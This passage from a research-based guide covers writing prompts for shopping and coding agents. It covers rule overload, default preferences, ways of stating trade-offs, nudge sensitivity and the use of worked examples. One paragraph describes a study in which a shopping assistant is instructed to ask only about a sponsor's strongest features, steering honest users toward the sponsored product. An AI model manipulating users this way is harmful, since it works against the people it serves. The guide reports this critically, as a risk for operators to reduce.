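| Developer-written files (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Up 2.4% | Cost up by at most 19% |

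None of these differences in success is convincing evidence of an effect. In the phone apps, agents strayed from the valid routes in 23% of their steps with directions and 28% without, on average across models. This is partly to be expected, since the directions described one of those routes. The effect on success varied by model. With directions, the success rate rose from 41% to 51% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell from 24% to 17% for GUI-Owl, and stayed at 63.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With one run per task in each condition, some of that variation is probably due to chance.

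The coding agents did follow their instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost of a task from the popular projects rose from $1.30 to $1.51. Overviews of the code, which agent developers recommend including, did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

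The study by Gloaguen and colleagues may understate the value of these files. The researchers counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, but developers often use the files to impose conventions that no test checks. The researchers had also used a model to rewrite the descriptions of the 138 tasks as detailed, precise specifications, which left less for the files to add. A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no improvement in correctness across three Python projects, though it could only rule out gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One method of supplying the file did reduce needless runs of the full test suite.

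Directions therefore seem most useful when the operator knows a faster route or the project does something in an unusual way. They add little when the agent could have found the same route itself.

### What happens as rules accumulate

Adding requirements to a prompt also makes models less likely to follow each one. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o followed each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 79.7% of the time.

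A modest drop for each rule is a large one for the whole list. If an agent follows each of *n* rules with probability *q*, and misses them independently, the chance that it follows all of them is

P(all followed) = *qⁿ*

With 19 rules, the chance of following all of them is about 78% when *q* is 0.987 but about 5% when *q* is 0.85. These figures are rough because real misses are not fully independent. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about the wording and layout of a reply. With 80 or more rules, no reply satisfied all of them, whether the rules appeared as plain text, prose, a table or a formatted list. This is less surprising given that, by the same calculation, even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of replies.

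Studies disagree about how many rules a model can be given before it follows them less reliably. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested performed reliably only up to five or six constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop beyond 15 constraints, and *Instruction Capacity* (2026) found a steady decline from the first added rules up to 128. The kind of rule explains some of the disagreement. When each rule only required including a certain keyword, the 24 model configurations in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) followed 92% to 100% of 10 rules, but 7% to 69% of 500. These studies mostly scored written text, so none of them gives a safe maximum for an agent whose rules apply at different steps.

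Rules can also conflict. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a requirement to make product descriptions easy to skim clashed with other formatting requirements. A shopping prompt could easily include "choose the cheapest pair" and "choose a well-reviewed brand" without specifying which comes first. A rule about method can also have side effects. When Cherep and colleagues told agents to avoid unnecessary actions, most of them favoured the product they were already looking at, possibly because of that instruction.

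Some models don't follow instructions that go against their usual behavior. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to choose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one reading test, the smallest model still gave the right answer to 96% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 4% for the largest. An operator who uses a small model to save money should test any instruction that asks for something unusual.

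### Leaving the rest to the model

One way to shorten a prompt is to leave out requirements the model meets anyway. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. When the researchers used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state, Llama 3.3 70B did 3.8% better on average with prompts that were over 40% shorter.

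Relying on a model's defaults is risky because they can change when the developer updates the model. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim. These are old models, but the update that reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's row preference was the same kind of change. An operator who leaves out a requirement should keep testing for it, and put it back in the prompt if the model stops meeting it after an update.

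OpenAI has moved toward leaving more to the model. In October 2026 it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The document now centres on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want and relies on the model's judgment for the rest. It still sets firm boundaries that users and operators cannot change.

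This position is reasonable for a developer, which can train a model to exercise that judgment, but an operator has to work with the model as it is. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and other models released before the revision, and found that such judgment still often failed when the instruction was incomplete. Their results also partly support OpenAI's position, since agents did better when the system prompt told them to look for the intent behind the words.

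### A rule for what to spell out

The evidence supports telling an agent what it cannot find out for itself and what it could do harm by guessing wrong, and leaving out other details until a test shows that they matter.

Under this rule, the goal and the constraints need the most detail of the five things a prompt can specify, because missing requirements caused the largest losses in these experiments. The prompt should include even a constraint the agent could discover itself if breaking it would be expensive, as with the customers who paid twice. The prompt should also say where the work ends and which actions need approval. The evidence for specifying stopping points is weaker, but one sentence is easy to add and might have saved Llama 3.1 8B dozens of turns. If the agent can reach the user, the prompt should tell it to look for missing facts first and then ask about what only the user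 knows.

A method belongs in the prompt when the usual way of doing the job would be wrong or slow. General background is rarely useful enough to include. If the list of rules is still long, the operator can enforce some of them in software instead. For example, a program that refuses any order above $120 enforces that limit every time, however many other rules the agent has to follow.

For Sarah's headphones, this leads to roughly the third request in the table. It gives the purpose, the price limit and the rule about paying, and lets the agent work out how to search.

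## How to state the user's values and preferences

The request for Sarah's headphones now has a purpose, a price limit and a rule about paying, but several pairs could still satisfy it. Which pair the agent should buy depends on what Sarah cares about. In experiments, one sentence about the user changed what agents chose, sometimes enough to cancel the effect of a badge. But agents also gave a word like "frugality" a meaning the user might not share, and they treated a phrase like "on a tight budget" as a reason to ignore almost everything except price.

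### Six values and six preferences

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built replicas of six websites (Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow) and set 14 tasks on them, from buying milk to buying a house near Chicago. The four agents were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. Some prompts stated one of six values: universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition or innovation. Others stated one of six preferences: cost savings, vegan, luxury, self-service, health consciousness or support for local businesses. A baseline prompt gave only the task. Of the 427 runs that reached the final page, 220 had a prompt that stated a value, 152 had one that stated a preference and 55 had the baseline prompt.

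The prompt introduced Sarah as a 30-year-old who valued, for example, tradition "in her daily life", and then defined tradition as respect for cultural, religious and family customs. The prompt also told the agent to report how it was thinking about that value. The same template covered preferences, so an agent might read that Sarah valued "Vegan".

Agents given a user's value usually began by interpreting it. When a user named Sarah valued tradition and wanted a coffee shop to work from, a DeepSeek agent wrote that it would look for "family-owned or long-established cafes" and then scanned the descriptions for signs of ownership. Agents given a preference more often went straight to a search term or a filter. GPT-4o, for example, typed "discount headphones" and filtered by price before comparing anything. These runs were more direct but less sensitive to anything the filter did not cover.

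Agents could misinterpret both values and preferences. They called organic milk innovative and treated a durable brand as a sign of universalism, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues had defined as concern for all people and for nature. One agent looking for a traditional coffee shop guessed that high ratings or certain prices might indicate one. Agents also misinterpreted preferences when the website had nothing that matched them. They mostly decided that "self-service" was satisfied because they were already doing the task online. Instructions seem to work better when they name something the agent can find on the page.

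To compare the agents' methods, the researchers broke each run into pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter, and scored the overlap between runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs with the same value or preference averaged 0.17, and runs with different ones averaged 0.08. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, because the researchers used each preference only where it applied. Two "vegan" runs were therefore more likely to involve the same website than two runs chosen at random.

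The baseline is also a weak control because its prompt left out Sarah, her age and the instruction to report on her values. One agent that was supposed to consider Sarah's health looked for women's shoes because she was "a 30-year-old woman". A better control would describe Sarah in the same words but give her no particular value.

### What agents choose when the prompt states no values

In the baseline runs, agents tended to choose products with low prices and high ratings. All the milk and headphones they bought came from the cheapest 40% of the options, and the headphones averaged the 9th percentile of price. The shoes they bought were closer to the middle, averaging $44.26 against $50.09 for all the suitable pairs. When agents couldn't clearly decide on price, they often chose a product for its good ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe these tendencies as default values of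 frugality and conformity. But there were only 55 baseline runs, about one for each combination of task and agent, so the figure for each product is based on roughly four purchases.

A much larger test found that the default depends on the model. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose hotel rooms in New York, with nothing in the prompt about the traveler. Five models took the first room listed in 88% to 100% of cases. For 20 of the others, Kireyev could estimate the exchange rate between quality and price, meaning how many dollars the model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point guest review score. The estimate comes from a logit model in which a room's utility depends on its review score and on the logarithm of its price. With coefficients *b*(review) and *b*(price), the rate for a $250 room is

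dollars per review point = *b*(review) / |*b*(price)| × 250

The rate ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. It also differed among closely related models, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. These rates are slopes, so they are easiest to interpret for small differences. GPT-5.4 would pay about $11 more for a tenth of a point, while Nano would pay about $50. On the same two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms that cost an average of $247 a night, compared with $393 for Phi-4 Mini.

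Kireyev converted results from studies of human hotel bookings to the same scale. People in those studies valued an extra review point at no more than about $61, which is less than the value implied by any of the 20 models' choices. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things and nobody has given people these exact choices. It still casts doubt on the generalization that agents are frugal by default, since they may be frugal when buying milk and headphones but spend freely on hotel rooms.

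Agents also have default preferences about things other than price. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict but the task mentions neither. A language model scored how far each agent's actions served each value. On a list of 14 everyday values, privacy ranked last or second to last for 13 of the 14 models tested. The program that runs the model also affected the ranking. When Dong and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a simple loop to an agent program called OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second on another list of values.

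*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a user can't state preferences in advance for every decision an agent will meet. The agent will therefore always rely on its defaults for some decisions. An operator can find the important defaults by testing the agent with the bare instruction on choices where, for example, the cheaper product requires more personal data. If a default would bother the user, the prompt needs a sentence stating the user's preference.

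### When a discount stands in for frugality

Gebreegziabher and colleagues added labels for discounts, best sellers and popular choices to six of the 14 tasks. In runs with a stated value, GPT-4o took an average of 5.86 steps on tasks without labels and 2.60 on tasks with them. Claude's average fell from 6.36 to 3.40 and DeepSeek's from 5.36 to 3.14. Operator's drop, from 4.62 to 3.83, was not statistically significant.

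These numbers can't show how much effect the labels had, because the tasks with labels may have been shorter anyway. For example, renting a car took more steps than buying a product. Controlling for the type of task helps only where one type includes tasks both with and without labels.

The agents' purchases are better evidence of the problem. When Sarah valued frugality, agents consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. This evidence doesn't depend on counting steps, because the cheaper pairs were on the same website. In the baseline runs, all the headphones agents chose came from the cheapest quarter of the options. Asking for frugality may therefore have led agents to a more expensive pair than stating no preference would have, though the study did not compare the two directly.

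The word "frugality" allowed for this because the prompt defined it as disciplined restraint in buying things and resourceful use of what one already has, which doesn't specify how to choose among headphones. Even the researchers coded applying a discount filter as one sign of a frugal outcome.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also report that longer runs matched the stated value better. Runs that they coded as aligned took 1.77 more steps on average than runs they coded as misaligned. They compared three groups (aligned, partly aligned and misaligned) and obtained F(2, 424) = 6.53. Eta squared, the share of the variation in step counts that the grouping explains, follows from those numbers:

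η² = (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424) = 0.03

The paper reports 0.13 and calls the effect medium to large, but 3% is small. The figure 424 also implies that the test included all 427 runs, even the 55 baseline runs, which had no stated value to match. And the labels alone could have produced the pattern if tasks with labels were both shorter and easier to get wrong. An operator therefore has little reason to expect that making an agent take more steps will make it more faithful to the user.

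### Naming a value without acting on it

Agents sometimes named a value in their reasoning but did not act on it, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues call a reasoning-action gap. Some agents choosing a café for Sarah, a user described as traditional, said they would look for a family-owned or long-established one. They then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. Others wrote about the environment but then put a discounted product in the cart.

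The café agents interpreted the value sensibly but then abandoned that interpretation, whereas the agent that called organic milk innovative misunderstood the value and acted on its odd interpretation. A clearer definition in the prompt could help the milk agent but would probably do little for the café agents.

The prompt may have made the gap look larger. It required agents to report how they were thinking about Sarah's value, so some may have mentioned tradition only because they had to. Three researchers each coded different parts of the reasoning data, so there is no way to check whether they would have agreed. The study shows that the gap occurs but gives little idea of how often it would occur with another prompt.

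An operator can narrow the gap by asking for something easy to verify. Instead of "Sarah values tradition", the operator could write "Choose a café whose page states that it is family-owned or has been open for at least 20 years, and quote the line. If you find none, tell me." The agent then has to produce a fact from the page, and the user can see when there isn't one. However, nobody has tested this wording.

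In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap outside shopping. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions for each. Every action expressed one of ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement or benevolence. This gave 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models answered them and completed a standard questionnaire about their values. In addition, 47 people completed the questionnaire and answered a sample of the questions.

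The values that models stated in the questionnaire only loosely matched the values they acted on. The correlation was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.41 for people. Both figures are imprecise because each is based on only ten values. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, so these figures don't show a real difference between models and people.

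The match may also be weak because both people and models mostly picked the most sensible advice, whichever value it expressed. The models' choices on the advice questions were almost identical to each other, and their average correlated at 0.99 with the people's average.

A second experiment is more useful for writing prompts. Huang and colleagues gave four models a value and asked which of four actions fit it best. The models were right 88.7% of the time. All four models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for the value of achievement. The loss reached 10% when the researchers counted only the questions a model had first answered correctly, but this exaggerates the loss because it leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right.

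The questions were requests for advice and involved no tools or web pages, so the result may not apply to agents. It is still a reason to write "choose the option that best fits this value" rather than "you are someone who holds this value". The first wording takes no more effort to write, and it also keeps the agent from inventing other traits for a character.

### One sentence that works like a switch

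Cherep and colleagues gave six of their models simpler descriptions of the user and again had them choose between two products. Each description raised or lowered the importance of price, ratings, or expert recommendations. For example, "The user is on a tight budget" raised the importance of price, and "The user is willing to pay more for a better product" lowered it.

When told that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents chose the nudged product almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and rating. Sentences about price and ratings also made one attribute dominate the rest. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the profiles act more like "categorical switches or thresholds" than like fine adjustments.

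That may be reasonable, since an agent that knows one thing about the user has good reason to rely on it, and the products in each pair were similar enough that the user would rarely lose much. But most people on a tight budget still care about quality. The researchers also tested a sentence with two criteria, "The user is on a tight budget, and values highly-rated products". It doesn't specify which criterion takes priority when the cheaper product has the lower rating, which is the only case in which the agent needs guidance.

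Suppose Sarah can choose from three pairs:

| Pair | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 3.9 stars |
| B | $60 | 4.6 stars |
| C | $115 | 4.7 stars |

An agent that switches to deciding on price alone buys A, and one that switches to ratings alone buys C. Neither buys B, although many people would. B costs $20 more than A for a much better rating, and it is almost as good as C for about half the price. An agent that switches this way will usually miss a good compromise, because a compromise is rarely the best option on any single criterion.

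Agents can also respond too little to the size of a price difference. In tests without a user description, Cherep and colleagues found that a small price advantage swayed agents nearly as much as a large one. If that also holds when the prompt includes a sentence about the user's budget, an agent could choose a product rated most of a star lower to save a dollar.

A vague phrase can push the agent the wrong way. Kireyev told six models to book on behalf of a "value-conscious" client. The phrase raised all six models' willingness to pay for a better review score, though many people would expect such a client to watch the price. For four of the models, the increase was much larger than the likely error. GPT-5.4 Mini went from $212 per review point to $427, and Gemma2 9B from $70 to $215. The models may have treated "value" as quality, which is defensible, but a client who meant low prices would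 pay more than they wanted.

### Four ways to state a trade-off

A trade-off is how much of one thing the user would give up for another. A prompt can express it as a ranking, thresholds, an exchange rate or examples of earlier choices. The table applies each form to the three pairs of headphones.

| Format | Wording | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "Price matters most, then the rating." | A | The rating counts only if prices tie |
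| Thresholds | "At most $70 and at least 4.3 stars." | B | Several products may qualify, or none |
| Exchange rate | "Pay up to $5 more for each extra tenth of a star." | B | Few people know their own rate |
| Example | "She paid $90 for a 4.5-star speaker instead of $60 for a 4.0-star one." | B or C | Many different rates fit one example |

A ranking is the easiest to write but carries the least information. If price is ranked first, an agent that takes the ranking literally will almost always decide on price alone, as with the switch, because two products seldom cost exactly the same. A milder version sorts criteria into levels. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave negotiating agents lists of goals, derived from numerical weights and marked critical, important or flexible. An agent can use such a list to decide what to concede first, but not how much it should get in return.

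Thresholds suit requirements that are truly absolute, such as a budget or an allergy, and Allouah and colleagues found that agents follow them well. But with a limit of $70, the agent rejects a perfect pair at $71, and if five pairs qualify, the thresholds don't determine which one to buy.

An exchange rate handles both cases. At $5 per tenth of a star, B's extra 0.7 stars over A are worth $35 to Sarah and cost only $20, so B is better than A. C costs $55 more than B for another 0.1 stars, which are worth only $5 to her, so B is also better than C. The rate also applies to products Sarah has never seen. But the agent has to do the arithmetic correctly, and a constant rate becomes implausible at the extremes, since a very low rating may mean that the headphones break. The rate therefore works best alongside a minimum rating and a maximum price.

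Percentages are less reliable than an exchange rate in dollars because the trade-off they express can change with the list of options. Suppose the prompt says that price and rating each count for 50%, and a program rescales each so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) uses this kind of scoring to choose among language models, and warns that the same weights can express different trade-offs when the range of options changes. With the three pairs above, prices span $75 and ratings span 0.8 stars, so each tenth of a star is worth about $9 and B wins. If the shop adds a $600 pair with 4.5 stars, prices span $560, each tenth is worth $70, and C wins, so Sarah spends $55 more even though she doesn't buy the new pair.

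A user can give examples of choices instead of stating a rate. Sarah's speaker cost $30 more than the alternative and was rated five tenths of a star higher, so each tenth was worth at least $6 to her. That rules out A but not C. If she had also refused to pay $40 more for two extra tenths, her rate would be below $20, leaving only B. Two choices can therefore replace a stated rate if she accepted the higher price in one and refused it in the other. An agent could still misread these choices, for instance by concluding that Sarah likes a certain brand.

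An agent that can talk to the user can collect such examples by asking which of two products the user would prefer, but the choice of question matters. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) instructs a shopping assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and leave out the competitor's. A user could answer every question honestly and still end up with the sponsor's product. An operator can reduce this risk by setting the questions before the assistant sees the products.

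The same paper shows how to combine formats. Its simulated shopper has a budget, and any product above it scores zero. For the rest, the score is

*U* = *w₁v₁*/10 + *w₂v₂*/10 + *w₃v₃*/10 − (*p* − *p*ₘᵢₙ)/400

where each *v* is a feature rated from 0 to 10, the weights *w* add up to one, *p* is the price and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest price on offer. If a feature has a weight of 0.5, one more point adds 0.05 to the score, the same as saving $20. An operator doesn't need to put the formula in the prompt. Writing it down is useful anyway, because it gives every set of products a best answer against which to check the agent.

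### Do agents follow stated priorities?

None of these studies compares all four formats on the same agent, but two tested whether agents follow stated priorities when values compete. Dong and colleagues gave three agents a ranking of five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that was far from the agent's usual one. With the ranking in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the right place, compared with one for a random order. The prompt had some influence, since care rose from fifth to second for GPT-5.4, though the target was first.

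Dong and colleagues also supplied the ranking as a skill, a set of instructions built into the program that runs the agent. With a skill, 3.7 of the five values were in the right place on average. The comparison with the prompt is biased toward skills, because the researchers counted each agent's best skill result from three programs but tested the prompt only in a fourth, simpler one. The gain also varied by model: GPT-5.4 went from no values in the right place to all five and Kimi K2.5 from one to three, while the averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had three with either method.

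*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied games in which a player's own gain conflicts with a common good, such as how much to take from a shared resource. The study used 24 descriptions of players with different priorities among their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, then estimated the weights that best explained the players' moves. The moves reflected the broad priorities, but the weights differed between models and between games. The preferences that the same models showed in standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not consistently predict how they played.

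*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) supports the last point. It reviews earlier studies of value conflicts and concludes that models have structured priorities, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. Asking an agent whether it will put Sarah's privacy before a discount is therefore a poor substitute for offering it a discount that would reduce her privacy.

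Only some pairs of values need such a test. Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives 12 conflicting pairs from this circle. Tradition and conformity are neighbors, so choosing a café by either one will usually give the same result. But a user who wants a restaurant to be both traditional and exciting has to say which matters more, or how much of one to give up for the other, because tradition and stimulation are opposites.

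For Sarah's headphones, the prompt could say: "Spend at most $120 and accept nothing below 4.0 stars. Within those limits, pay up to $5 more for each extra tenth of a star. Compare final prices, not discounts." To test it, the operator can offer two pairs that differ by two tenths of a star, which makes a $10 price difference the break-even point. The agent should buy the better-rated pair when it costs $4 or $8 more, and the cheaper pair when the difference is $12 or $16. If it chooses the cheaper pair every time, it is taking the rate as a general instruction to favor low prices and not applying the $5 figure. The operator should also run the same choices without the sentence about the rate, in case the model would pay about $5 per tenth of a star by default.

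## Whether to ask for reasoning or give examples

An agent told to pay up to $5 for each extra tenth of a star has to do some arithmetic before it buys. The operator could ask it to write out its steps, show it worked examples of similar purchases, or raise its reasoning setting, which controls how much step-by-step thinking the model does before it acts. In experiments, asking for steps and showing examples did not reliably make agents harder to sway. Higher reasoning settings cost much more and made agents less likely to accept a preselected option, but in one simulated shop they also made agents slightly more likely to follow a satisfaction rating.

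### What each method changes

Asking for reasoning, usually called chain-of-thought prompting, adds a request such as "think step by step" to the prompt *p*. The model then writes reasoning, *r*, and produces its action from text that now includes *r*. Giving examples, or few-shot prompting, adds earlier tasks to *p* along with the actions someone took, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Raising the reasoning setting lets the model write a longer *r* without changing the operator's wording. This reasoning is often in a separate trace that the user sees only in part.

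In the notation for an agent's policy, reasoning turns each action into two draws, first of *r* and then of *a*:

π(*a* | *p*, *hₜ*, *oₜ*) = Σ P(*r* | *p*, *hₜ*, *oₜ*) × P(*a* | *p*, *hₜ*, *oₜ*, *r*)

The sum includes everything the model might write as *r*, so reasoning can move a choice in either direction. The model becomes more likely to buy a pair of headphones if it works out that the pair costs $20 more but has extra stars worth $35 to Sarah, or if it writes that the pair's "best seller" badge suggests satisfied customers.

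### The basket game

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested all three methods with a game that psychologists designed for people. Every choice in the game has an exact score, and unlike the ABxLab shopping experiments, which Cherep also led, the game involves no products.

The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize. The numbers of prizes in the baskets are hidden. There can be anywhere from 0 to 10 prizes of each type, and the average is 5. The values of the prize types always add up to 30 points. The player can pay to reveal a cell, usually 2 points, and eventually picks one basket:

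score = Σ (points per prize × number of those prizes in the basket) − cost of reveals

The grid below comes from the game instructions printed in the preprint *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025). The player has revealed three cells for 6 points. The last row is an added calculation that fills each hidden cell with the average value, 5.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
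|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize A (23 points) | ? | 4 | ? | 5 | ? |
| Prize B (7 points) | ? | ? | 3 | ? | ? |
| Expected total | 150 | 127 | 136 | 150 | 150 |

The player picks Basket 4, which holds five A prizes and four B prizes, and scores 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, or 137 after subtracting 6 points for the reveals. A player who picks baskets at random without revealing anything averages 150, which is 13 points more. The third reveal was a poor use of 2 points because it showed the less valuable prize. Revealing the A prizes in Basket 1 instead would have been worthwhile if the chance of finding six or more was above about 9% (2/23 = 0.087), since each extra A prize adds 23 points. The best possible strategy averages about 184 points.

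Cherep and colleagues added four kinds of nudges and ran each of 14 models through roughly 300 to 340 rounds for each combination of nudge and prompting method. The human figures come from the original psychology experiments.

| Nudge | What the player gets | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | An offer of the basket with the most prizes, whatever their value | 88% took it | 99% to 100% for six models |
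| Suggestion | A recommended random basket, with one of its cells revealed for free | 35% took it early, 25% late | Eight models took early ones significantly more often |
| Highlight | One random row that costs 1 point per cell instead of 3 | 57% looked there first when another prize was worth more | 83% to 100% for eight models |
| Optimal | Six cells revealed in advance, three of them chosen to help | Earned 175 points, against 163 with random cells | GPT-5 earned 180, against 172 |

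These rates alone do not show that the models chose badly, because the default was a good basket on average. People earned 161 points without a default and 175 with one, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 with one. In the preprint, four models that took essentially every default averaged 179.5, slightly more than people, who sometimes turned it down. People were not especially discerning either, since they accepted the offer at the start about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. The offer gave players useful information by telling them that the default basket pays the most when all prizes are equally valuable, but this can mislead them when values differ. With the prizes in the grid above, a basket with three A and nine B prizes has more prizes than one with six A and five B prizes, but is worth 132 points instead of 173.

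The results with suggestions are better evidence of a problem. A random basket is worth 150 points on average, so a player who always accepts one misses the extra points a good search would earn. People still earned 171 to 174 points when they received suggestions, but most models earned 137 to 166. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched people.

The highlight falls between these two cases. Looking at cells in the highlighted row used fewer points, so this "nudge" changed the incentives, and the rates in the table show only where the player looked first. Starting there wastes a point or so if the prize is worth little, but it doesn't commit the player to a bad basket. Two older models often failed to start there even when the row also held the most valuable prize. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 24% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 1%, compared with 94% for people. People averaged 168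 points without a highlight and 175 with one. With it, some models earned about as much as people, but others earned only 141 to 155.

The paper's conclusions changed as the researchers added models. A workshop version, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* (2024), tested only defaults. The 2025 preprint tested all four nudges on eight models, the newest of which was o3-Mini, and found that none of the prompting methods removed their sensitivity. The published paper added six newer models, including the four that matched people on suggestions, so the preprint's finding that all models are oversensitive applies to the older models. The published paper also used a different statistical model, which may be why its human rates for suggestions, 35% and 25%, differ from the preprint's 37% and 34%.

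### Asking for steps and showing human games

In the basket game, asking models to reason step by step had little effect on how many cells they revealed and did not stop nudges from affecting them. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without revealing any cells, while GPT-4o Mini often revealed whole rows or columns. A general request to think does not include the rule that a reveal is worth buying only if it could change the choice.

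In the few-shot condition, Cherep and colleagues put 12 games played by people into the prompt, half with a nudge and half without. The examples made the way some models searched more like the way people do. The researchers measured this with *D*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the default game, GPT-4o's *D* was at least 0.71 with instructions alone and at most 0.34 with the examples. But the models remained more sensitive to nudges than people were.

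The examples also led one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to start accepting defaults. With instructions alone, it had always declined the default at the start of a round, though it could still pick that basket later. In the example games, people had accepted half of the defaults. The test was limited because these examples showed ordinary human play, including acceptance of random suggestions, which made them better suited to making a model act like a person than to making it choose well. Examples in which a player checks a suggested basket and rejects it might have worked better, but the researchers did not test that.

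### Examples have to match the task

Worked examples can also fail when they resemble the wrong task. The clearest demonstration is *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested models that are now obsolete. It studied ReAct, a popular method in which the prompt contains examples of an agent writing a thought, acting, reading the result and writing another thought. The agents did chores in a text-based household, such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet or heating food. There were six types of chores, and the standard prompt contained two examples of the same type as the task.

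The researchers then replaced one or both examples with examples of another chore. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Both examples match | One matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% |

Every model failed almost completely when neither example matched the task, even though the chores share most of their actions and a person who had seen one would have little trouble with another. In another test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

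The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus attempted only 60 tasks per condition. Every condition also included examples, so the results can't show how much of the collapse came from lacking the right example and how much from imitating the wrong one. If imitation was the cause, operators would do better to give no example than a poor one.

Verma and colleagues also replaced the thoughts in the examples with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They concluded that the content of the thoughts mattered little. That conclusion fits the results for the three GPT models, whose success rates stayed about the same or rose. But Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

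A later version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added newer models, including GPT-4o, and WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products. Agents there shopped for specific items, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. Bhambri and colleagues again concluded that success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task, and very little on the written thoughts between actions.

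In the 2026 basket results, the examples came from the same game the models were playing, and the models still followed nudges too readily. Closely matched examples may help an agent carry out a task without teaching it when to trust a cue. Current agents can also do many tasks without any examples, so the 2024 collapse probably overstates the effect a mismatched example would have now. None of these studies measured that effect with a 2026 model.

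The older results suggest that an operator who wants to include examples can use one of each kind of task as a safeguard. When Verma and colleagues gave the models one example of each of the six chores, with the matching one last, the three models whose context windows could fit the prompt did about as well as with two matching examples. A shopping agent that buys both headphones and groceries could get one example of each. The examples should also differ in which option the agent picks. If it buys the best-rated product in every example, it may learn to do the same for Sarah, even when another pair is a better deal.

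### Paying for more reasoning

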